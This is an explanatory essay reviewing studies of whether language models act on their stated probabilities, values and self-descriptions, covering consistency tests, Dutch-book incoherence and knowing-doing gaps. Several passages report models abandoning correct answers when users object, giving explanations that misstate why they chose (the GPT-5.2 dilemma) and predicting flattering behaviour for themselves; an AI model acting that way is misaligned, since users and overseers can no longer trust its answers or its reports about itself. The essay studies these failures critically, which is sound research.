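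Yamin and colleagues took the probability and the diagnosis from separate conversations, so some mismatches may also come from differences between the conversations. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probability for a case depends partly on the reasoning that comes before it. A model that reached 40% in one conversation and 25% in the other could have acted on its belief both times and still appeared inconsistent.

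### Is predictability enough for belief?

A hospital spreadsheet might give each patient a risk score based on age, weight and medical history, and recommend a test if the score is above a cut-off. That single number would perfectly predict its recommendations. Few people would say the spreadsheet believes a patient is ill, though some interpretationists might say it does, in a very thin sense. So if the strong models have beliefs, it can't be only because a single number predicts their answers.

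Unlike the spreadsheet, the models weren't programmed with a risk score and a cut-off for each domain, and they could take in a long transcript of people accusing one another. But the setup made it easier for them to be consistent, because every question came with the full patient profile or transcript and an instruction to reason before answering. A woman who can't remember 17 × 23 will still give the same answer every time if she works it out correctly. Likewise, a model may reach similar probabilities in 16 separate conversations because it reasons about the same text in a similar way, even if it keeps no lasting belief about the patient.

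Twelve of the 13 decisions also stated a threshold, a cost or a payoff. If a model is told to recommend a test when the probability of disease is at least 20%, the obvious way to answer is to estimate the probability and compare it with 20%. Doing this shows that the model can follow instructions using its own estimate, but not that it would use the estimate when booking appointments for a clinic that never mentions probabilities. The plain choice of whether to screen a patient comes closer to testing that, but it was only one of the 16 questions.

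Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They claim that the idea of belief is useful for predicting what capable models will do. For those models, the results are strong evidence that a stated probability is related to at least some of the model's other outputs. Interpretationists will find this close to what they mean by belief, at least for single decisions about one unknown fact. Dispositionalists will want to know whether the model has other dispositions associated with belief, such as looking for evidence when it is unsure. Representationalists will want to know what inside the network plays the role of z.

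### Forecasts that contradict one another

A model that answers several related questions may give probabilities that can't all be right, which makes it unclear which one to compare with its choice. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that some consistent view of the world could produce it, exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees such a profit a Dutch book.

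Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on shares. In one example of a Dutch book from their results, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the range just above, but in another conversation it gave an 81.67% chance for the two ranges combined. A gambler could buy a £1 ticket on each of the narrow ranges, for 40p and 38.33p, and sell a £1 ticket on the combined range for 81.67p. He would keep the difference of about 3.3p whatever happened, because whenever he had to pay out on the ticket he sold, he would collect the same amount on one of the tickets he bought. Divided across the three tickets, his profit is about 1.1p for each pound staked, and Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit of this kind as their measure of incoherence.

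The models answered 14 such questions about each share in separate conversations. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2% of the stakes for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. Profits grew when the researchers added questions that linked two shares or several days. Irrelevant remarks could also make the forecasts less coherent. Mentioning that the asker's phone battery was at 70% had this effect on GPT-OSS-120B, and the most disruptive remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

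When the researchers repeated the questions, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were the same on all five occasions, so its contradictions didn't come from giving a new answer each time, as people did in Wolff and Folli's experiment. But the contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions in one message.

Coherence doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. Coherence also doesn't show that the model believes its forecast. Andrews and Sarkar say explicitly that they are measuring answers, which may or may not reflect beliefs. A model that makes 14 numbers add up may only be doing arithmetic. Incoherence doesn't rule out belief, since people's probabilities often fail to add up too, but it makes the word-deed test harder to score. In the example, a bet on the combined range at 80p fits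 the 81.67% that the model stated for that range, but not the 78.33% that its other two answers imply.

Yamin and colleagues found that models that met their two conditions well didn't necessarily do well on this kind of check. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill, leaving out one detail such as age group, and compared the answer with the weighted average of the probabilities it gave when that detail was included. If a model gives 50% for the older half of patients and 10% for the younger half, it should give 30% when it isn't told which half a patient is in. The gap between the two figures was typically much larger for the models than for a simple statistical program.

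Pal and colleagues tested how models revise their probabilities. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, asked how likely the patient was to have diabetes, then gave it the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the one the model should have reached from its first answer and its own estimates of how likely the new measurements were. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. The researchers measured these probabilities with single-letter answers, which, as explained earlier, may account for some of the gaps.

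### Taking on work they can't do

A model that accepts jobs it then fails to complete may be ignoring its own estimates of success, or those estimates may be too high. To distinguish these explanations, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of nine imaginary contracts to write short computer programs. The model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a faulty one. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could complete about half of them, and ran 512 such series. Before each contract, the model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and it stated how likely it was to succeed and whether it would accept.

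All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures, but their decisions closely fitted their estimates. For each model and each level of earnings, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold of estimated success that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined, and nearly all its decisions fell on the correct side. If a model took on too much work, this was mainly because its estimates were too high.

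They also used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to mind losing money. If u(w) is the value it places on having earned w dollars, and p is the threshold at which it is undecided, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model that has earned nothing needs a 70% chance of success before it accepts an offer that earns it $1 if it succeeds and loses it $1 if it fails. If we set the value of earning nothing at 0 and of earning $1 at 1, then losing $1 has a value of −0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about −2.3. The model acts as if losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. These figures are invented, but every model in the experiment was risk-averse in this sense.

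The close fit between estimates and decisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model gave both in the same line of text, with the estimate first. The model could have written a decision to match that number even if the number would not otherwise have guided it. Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for estimates and decisions in separate conversations, and they found that the two matched less closely.

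A further difficulty is distinguishing caution from unstated doubt. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of its offers, which is the ideal rate, although its stated chances of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues conclude that it is highly averse to risk. But it may instead have lost confidence after its failures and been slow to lower its stated estimates. The instructions had warned it that failing at a contract it accepted meant it was overconfident and should be more careful. Because the researchers inferred the model's attitude to risk from the same decisions, their method can't separate these explanations. GPT-4.1 changed neither its estimates nor its decisions much, and earned roughly nothing.

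### Giving way to a user who objects

A model also acts on its confidence when a user says its answer is wrong and the model must decide whether to keep that answer. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it doesn't give way more often when it is more confident. This standard doesn't set how often a model should give way overall, so a model that rarely does and one that often does can both meet it.

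Pal and colleagues tested this with questions about general knowledge, science, arithmetic and computer code. They challenged each answer without giving any reason to doubt it, for instance by saying it was incorrect. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether models stood by the more confident ones more often. A score of 1 means that models stood firm more often with each step up in confidence, and −1 means that they did so less often with each step. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

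These scores depend heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. One method was to ask the model whether its answer was true and take the probability it gave to replying T. Another, used only for the three smaller open models, was to ask the question 100 times and count how often the same answer came back. On the general knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 by the first method and 0.64 by the second. So the same behaviour looks almost completely contrary to the model's confidence or fairly consistent with it, depending on which measure of confidence we use.

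A model can also give way in line with its confidence but at the wrong times. On the questions about code, GPT-4o was more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring 0.86 against 0.59. But GPT-4o stood by 95% of its correct answers and 87% of its wrong ones, whereas Gemini stood by all its correct answers and only 56% of its wrong ones. Whether Gemini stood firm was therefore a much better guide to whether it was right. Gemini may have been using information that its measured confidence left out, like the model that gave all 200 patients the same 30% chance but tested the more likely ones, or it may have worked through the code again and found its mistake.

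## Do models behave as they say they would?

Pal and colleagues challenged GPT-4o's answers to find out when it gives way to a user who objects. A tester could also ask the model how often it would give up a correct answer under pressure. Unlike a forecast about shares or a patient, its reply would be a claim about itself, which its own behaviour would make true or false. If it replies that it would keep its answer and then gives it up, the first thing we learn is that it was wrong about itself.

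A model that doesn't behave as it said it would may still have believed what it said. A man who calls himself a patient driver and then honks at a learner has described himself inaccurately, but he may be sincere. To find out whether he believes he is patient, we would look at whether he acts on that belief, for example by offering to teach his nephew to drive. Most experiments on models test only whether the model's description of itself is accurate.

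Models also state their values and predict what a character they are playing would do. A stated value is compatible with many different acts, as psychologists found when they compared people's general attitudes with their specific actions. A prediction about a character is partly a claim about people like that character.

### An opinion and a summer camp

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, built the Words and Deeds Consistency Test from 1,225 pairs of questions. The first question in each pair asks for a view, and the second asks for a choice in a described situation. One pair first asks whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. It then casts the model as a summer camp counsellor choosing between an obstacle course that tests each child's skills and a challenge in which the children rely on one another. The test counts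 a model as inconsistent if it favours cooperation but picks the obstacle course.

Random answers would match in half of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's answers matched in 76%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 66% and Llama 2 7B Chat's in 49%. Using the earlier correction for people playing games, we estimate that GPT-4 Turbo's choices followed its stated view in about 52% of pairs and were random in the rest, which is similar to the result for the players in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment. All twelve models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

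Some answers are unfairly counted as mismatches. In one pair, the first question is whether making your parents proud has been a main goal in your life, and the second is a choice between a job at the prestigious company your parents dreamed of and one at a smaller company that suits your interests. Someone could truthfully answer yes to the first and choose the smaller company.

Some of the matches are also weaker evidence of consistency than they look. GPT-4 Turbo did best on ethical questions, where its answers matched in 84% of pairs, but these questions have an approved answer. A model that independently gave the approved answer to each question in a pair 91% of the time would match in 0.91² + 0.09², or about 84%, of pairs.

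Xu and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training small models to reverse their answers to one kind of question. The trained answers changed far more than the answers to the paired questions, and many of the paired answers moved in the wrong direction. This supports the worry that post-training can change what a model says without changing what it chooses. When the researchers also generated matching situations and trained on them, one model's consistency rose to 86%, compared with 71% when they only repeated the original questions.

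### Professed values in models and people

Xu and colleagues tested no people, so their scores can't show whether models are more inconsistent than people. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the same two tasks to ten models and 55 people. They kept only the results of the 47 people who passed enough attention checks.

The first task was a standard questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people, which each participant rated from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". The ratings give a score for each of ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. For the second task, called ValAct-15k, the researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Two language models wrote actions to express each value, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each. All but one of the models answered every question, the remaining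 model answered a tenth of them, and each person answered about 110.

In one scenario, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without discussing it with her first. The options include insisting that he consult her in future, proposing a meeting to clarify what they had agreed, and reminding him of the family traditions they both promised to uphold. Each action represents a value, and participants "enact" the values whose actions they choose most often.

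The correlation between professed and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each figure is based on only ten pairs of numbers, one pair for each value. With so few pairs, a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the experiment doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. The figures also seem to describe each group's average profile, which could hide people who do act on their own values.

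If a weak correlation on this test proved that models don't mean what they say about their values, it would prove the same about people. A better explanation may be that the test connects values to actions too loosely. For example, someone who cares deeply about tradition may still propose a meeting with her former partner instead of lecturing him on family traditions, because the lecture would only annoy him.

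People and models may also be inconsistent for different reasons. When the researchers repeated a few scenarios with the options in a different order, people chose the same action only 69% of the time, so part of their inconsistency was wavering. The models' choices hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or added randomness to the answers, so their inconsistency was a stable difference between how they rated themselves and what they chose.

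Individual people differed greatly in the values they enacted, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. The models enacted nearly identical values, with correlations of 0.99 or more for every pair. The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' profile. Another model's choices, or people's average choices, therefore predicted which values a model's choices would favour much better than the model's own self-ratings did. One reason may be that some actions were better advice, whoever was choosing.

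### When a rating isn't a forecast

Andric (2025) reports in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* that models overestimate their own altruism. He asked 24 models to rate themselves on 15 statements from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65, which he converted to 77.5% by treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%. The models then chose between a selfish and a generous option in 17 situations, three times each, and picked the generous one 65.6% of the time.

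The arithmetic is correct, but the 12-point gap doesn't show that the models were wrong about themselves. A woman who rates her generosity at 6 out of 7 isn't predicting that she will choose the generous option five times out of six. The options were also extreme, such as keeping or donating all of $100. And the models were advising a friend instead of choosing for themselves, so advice not to swim out to a drowning stranger may be cautious rather than selfish. Andric acknowledges that the advice framing changes what the test measures.

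Models that claimed more altruism tended to choose the generous option more often. The correlation was 0.36, but with only 24 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.66. However, Grok 4 Fast's self-rating was higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (89% against 81%), and it chose the generous option less often (56% against 85%).

A fairer comparison uses a model's answers to predict specific choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses answers that models gave outside a game to estimate how much weight they give to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, equality and the environment. It then predicts their choices in the final round, when they have no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the results most consistently for the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment,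 the differences depended on the game and the model.

The available options can also determine whether models' words and actions appear to match. In Andric's pilot, models could choose a balanced option, and every model did so every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested the effect of such options by comparing models' stated values with their choices in scenarios. It reports that the match improved considerably when models could say they had no preference between two values, because this removed comparisons on which they had no clear view. But when the scenarios also offered a neutral answer, many models kept choosing it, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Depending on which of these results a tester saw, they could conclude that models act on their stated values or that they ignore them.

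### Predicting a character

Some researchers use language models to simulate people in social experiments, so they need to know whether a model's simulated people behave as the model says such people would. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Trust Game. The first player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back, so a first player who sends more is showing more trust.

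The researchers had each of three models play the first player as 50 different characters, each with an age, education, political views and personality traits. Separately, they asked each model how a trait such as age affects trust or the amount people send. They then compared how the model ranked groups, such as age groups, with how those groups ranked by the average amount its characters sent.

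They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three groups, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5. The median across nine traits ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked about the trait. All three models correctly predicted how openness to experience would affect their characters, but none predicted the order for education. Some perfect scores mean little, because a trait with only two groups, such as US citizenship, can score only 1 or −1, and a random guess gets 1 half the time.

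Explaining the game before asking for the rankings didn't help. When the researchers asked for dollar amounts, the models got the order right more often in some cases but exaggerated how much the traits mattered. We might expect this if the models described stereotypes that had less influence on their characters once each character had many other traits.

The researchers also reminded each model of its own rankings by adding them to the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B's median rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.40 to 1.00, but Gemma 2 27B's fell from 0.40 to about zero. When the researchers altered the rankings slightly before adding them, no model followed them well. So the two Llama models weren't just following any ranking they were given, though with only 50 characters some of these changes may be due to chance.

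For individual characters, each model forecast how much it would send in each of up to six rounds against a player who always returned the same amount. Its error was the average difference between the amounts it forecast and the amounts it sent. A model that forecast $5, $5 and $4 and then sent $5, $3 and $2 would have an average error of $1.33. Errors generally grew for later rounds, except for Llama 3.1 8B against the two more generous opponents, where they stayed level or fell slightly.

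*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that assigning models a personality changed how they described their own traits, as intended, but had little or no consistent effect on what they did in behavioural tasks. These models were playing characters on request, so the mismatch may show only that they played the part badly.

### Would another model's answer do as well?

A man who predicts that he'll brush his teeth tonight will probably be right, but a stranger could have predicted the same. Likewise, a model's accurate description of itself may reflect only what assistants generally do, since they have similar training and often behave alike. A test for self-knowledge therefore needs to compare the model's predictions about itself with predictions made without consulting it.

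In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour on nine tests, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and giving way to users. They used nine models but counted them as twelve, because they ran three both with and without step-by-step reasoning. For each test, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In the test of giving way, for example, they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in different exam subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give way in any subject.

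| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |
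| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

A model's account of itself predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than other models' accounts of themselves did (0.35). Part of this difference probably arises because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. When Blandfort and Pawar compared one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. So a model's description of itself seems to have fitted other models almost as well as it fitted the model giving it.

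This would be unsurprising if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know about any of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's reliably measured behaviour was its own. They calculated this share as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation any predictor could reach given measurement error. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for instance, just over half of that behaviour is specific to the model.

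The share was only about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model found hard, but about 0.97 in tests of whether agents followed a policy. Even on the two policy tests, where there was most to know, models' predictions about themselves scored only 0.11 and 0.22, while the average of other models' answers scored 0.24 and 0.21. These tests involve long interactions, though, and the models saw only the start of each one. Across all nine tests, self-predictions based on the exact questions did add a little to what other models' behaviour already predicted.

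Models that had only a description of the situation made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. They predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves on tests where a high rate is harmful, and higher rates on the test of ability, where a high rate is good. Larger models weren't clearly better at describing themselves, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

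If an assistant says it would refuse to lie for a customer, and then refuses, the match may show only that it knows what assistants usually do. A tester should ask other models the same question and check whether their answers predict the refusal just as well. Tests of preferences need the same check. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose, and all twenty had similar preferences. If one of them said which tasks it liked and then picked them, another model's statement might have predicted the choice too.

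A generic description can still be sincere. A woman who thinks she drives like everyone else will describe ordinary driving when asked about her own, and she may believe what she says. Blandfort and Pawar's results count against the idea that a model has special knowledge of how it will behave, but they don't show that its descriptions are insincere.

### Predictions closer to the act

Models are more consistent when they act immediately after stating a decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' announced decisions with their next actions. When two models had to label their final decision, their actions differed from it 0.7% and 1.8% of the time. Without labels, the measured mismatch was 26% and 22%, but the program that extracted decisions from their reasoning had often picked an option the model had mentioned and rejected.

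An agent that has just written "raise" can read that word when it acts, so it needs no self-knowledge to match its action to its statement. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own output without first writing it out. In one task, models had to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in the answer they would give. In another, they had to predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. Across these and two other tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

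A model's explanation of an answer can also help an observer predict its answer to a similar question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models judge cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. Across the 18 models tested, explanations reduced the predictors' errors by between 11% and 37%. A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, would be a 30% reduction. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

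The self-descriptions in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment failed to beat this kind of baseline. Some explanations were badly misleading. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

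Blandfort and Pawar suggest why models might have some information about a single answer but little about their general behaviour. The calculation that produces an answer may contain information about that answer, which the model can learn to report, but no single calculation represents how often the model gives way to users across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their general behaviour by training them on records of it. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new descriptions of themselves partly matched how they had behaved before training.

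## Why do models fail to act on what they can state?

A model can work out the right move in a game, write it down and then make a different one. Researchers call this failure to act on its own correct statements a knowing-doing gap. A model may misdescribe its own habits because nothing inside it represents them, but that can't explain this gap.

### Calculating the best button and pressing another

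*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between what models can state and what they do, using bandit problems. In these problems, the model chooses among buttons that give random rewards, some higher on average than others, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. If it keeps pressing the best button it has found so far, it may never discover a better one.

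A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward and pressing the button with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t ÷ n), where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. Suppose one button has averaged a reward of 0.5 over 20 presses and another has averaged 0.4 over 2 presses. Their totals are about 1.06 and 2.16, so the algorithm presses the second, which might be much better than it looks. The algorithm presses any button that hasn't been tried before it presses either of these.

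The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. Its calculation gave the correct button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time, but 64% in the paper's introduction), and pressed the one the algorithm recommended only 21% of the time.

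The model seems to have struggled mainly with pressing buttons it knew nothing about. Without these instructions, it tried only about 65% of the buttons in a row of ten, and 45% in a row of twenty. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in the record of past presses, even if its rewards were low. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training on text prediction, where continuing a pattern is often right.

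Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B model and a 9B one on the games themselves, reinforcing the reasoning and presses that earned more. Both models earned more afterwards, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons, especially when the training also rewarded it for pressing a new one. The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Higher earnings and more exploration show that the models acted better, but they don't show that the models' presses now followed from what they wrote. The researchers also didn't train the 27B model, whose calculations they had checked. A 2B model that learned to copy the algorithm's presses, without writing any reasoning, came close to the algorithm's results.

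### From reasoning to conclusion

Gemma may have drawn the wrong conclusion from its calculation, or it may have reached the right conclusion and failed to act on it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a knowing-doing gap in poker, but it uses a single score that doesn't show which of these steps failed. A separate language model rated how well each player's actions matched the player's written reasoning, from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 1.53 for the small Qwen2.5-3B to 1.85 for o4-mini.

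In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang separated the step from reasoning to decision from the step from decision to action. As the previous section described, his models almost always made the move they had just announced. To check the earlier step, he had Claude Haiku 4.5 write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. Pot odds are the bet a player must match, divided by the size of the pot after matching it. A player who must add 10 chips to a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or about 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet).

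In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, with pot odds of 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. Under the rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. Wang found 218 mistakes of this kind, and all but one were too cautious. If Haiku had been unable to compare the two numbers, it would have erred in both directions. When he told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and not comment on the quality of the hand, these mistakes fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

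Misapplying the rule accounted for about a third of Haiku's classifiable errors. The rest came from bad estimates of the chance of winning or from hands close to a threshold. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, misapplied the rule in only 3% of its decisions, compared with 11% for Haiku in the same test. In poker, then, the models sometimes reached conclusions that did not follow from their reasoning. Gemma may have failed in the same way, since Schmied and colleagues compared its calculations directly with its presses.

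The researchers supplied the rules, so neither result shows a model acting against its own view of the game. A cook who reads out a recipe and then halves the salt because she thinks the recipe is wrong is acting on her belief. Haiku's remark about several opponents reads like a similar disagreement with the rule, which used only two numbers. The model's decision did conflict with the rule it restated, but the model may never have accepted that rule.

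### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to write one

Testing a model on a concept instead of a rule avoids this problem, because a model that explains what a rhyme is has no obvious reason to disagree with its own explanation. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked.

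The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed at 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example of it and 40% of those that asked for a change to an existing example. They also made mistakes about 27% of the time when sorting examples from non-examples. The reported failure rate for sorting is 0.55 because that figure is doubled so that pure guessing scores 1.

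Mancoridis and colleagues compare such definitions to the false villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which produces a recognisable pattern of errors. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to show that a person has understood. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, the same questions are much weaker evidence that a model has understood.

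A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also find it easier to define a concept than to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than comparing people's scores on the same tasks. Some of the tasks also involved fine judgements, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. The critic also objects that doubling the error rate inflates the numbers. This is partly fair. Correcting for guessing is reasonable on a yes-or-no question, but readers could easily take 0.55 to mean that models got more than half of the answers wrong.

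The critic prefers another of their measures, incoherence. A model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then says in a separate conversation which of the two it is. The measure checks whether the model agrees with itself rather than with a human grader. Guessing again scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.04.

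R1 nevertheless did badly at sorting other people's examples (0.47) and at changing them (0.52). It may consistently apply a concept that differs from the graders', or it may only produce examples that are easy to judge. GPT-4o's self-contradictions are better evidence that a definition was disconnected from the rest of what a model did. Even these could partly reflect lack of skill, since a model may fail to write a slant rhyme but understand the concept well enough to recognise one, much like Ryle's critic, who writes dreadful prose himself.

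### Knowing when to use a calculator

Models can also fail to act on information that researchers find inside them. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested whether four small models call a tool when they need one. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question if it made even one mistake. Then they gave each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

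The models made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's most common mistake was using the calculator when it didn't need to, which it did on 38% of the problems. It also failed to use the calculator in about a quarter of the cases where it needed it, but these failures made up only 3.5% of the problems. Llama 3.2 3B mostly made the opposite mistake, failing to use the calculator when it needed it on 39% of the problems.

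Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether the tool was necessary, and another to predict whether the model was about to call it. In most of the errors made by Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first probe was right about whether the tool was necessary, in many cases with high confidence. They infer that the models usually recognise the need for a tool but don't turn that recognition into a call. When they used the first probe's output to decide whether to make the call, Qwen3-8B's errors on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, though on factual questions they fell only from 30.5% to 19.9%.

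This shows that the activations contain information about what the model can do, but it is less clear that the model recognises anything. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it might just detect that a sum has thirty terms and associate long sums with wrong answers. Similarly, a doctor can tell from a man's pulse that he is ill even if the man doesn't believe it. The researchers could make a model call a tool, or stop it from calling one, by changing its activations along the direction the second probe used. They didn't run this test on the first probe because no output would show whether they had changed the model's recognition of its need, and they describe the evidence from that probe as correlational.

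Cheng and colleagues also had the models say, before answering each question, whether they needed a tool. These replies matched the models' real needs poorly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered no for every factual question. So the models mostly could not state the information that the probe found. The gap here is between what researchers can read inside a model and what the model does, and someone applying the word-deed test would not see it.

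After answering, the models mostly acted on their answers. On the arithmetic problems, their tool use contradicted their answers between 2% and 20% of the time. Asking also changed what they did. Between 18% and 49% of their choices differed from those they made when nobody asked, depending on the model and the type of question. If a tester asks for a belief before observing a choice, her question may therefore have produced the behaviour she observes.

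### A gap measured in lost value

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what an agent believes, what it values and how it chooses. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moved around a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. It had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. Before every move it saw the whole map and whether it held the key, wrote out its reasoning and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. For comparison, they also had the model choose moves from the map without reasoning first.

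They estimated the model's beliefs with probes for its position, the key and the door, and combined the results into a probability for each possible situation. They inferred its values from its choices by scoring every situation so that the moves it chose tended to lead to higher scores. In their formula, the probability of choosing a move is proportional to e raised to the score of the situation it leads to. A move leading to a score one point higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

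Given the decoded belief, the belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model made. For example, the probes might put an 80% chance on the agent being in cell A and 20% on cell B. Moving up would be worth 2 points from A and nothing from B, and moving right would be worth 1 point from A and 3 from B.

- Up: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Right: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

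If the model moves right, the gap is 0.2. An agent that knew which cell it was in would go up from A and right from B, and could expect 2.2 points. The difference between 2.2 and 1.6 is the number of points lost by not knowing the cell. Okcu and colleagues count this loss separately, so their measure doesn't count a lack of information as a bad choice.

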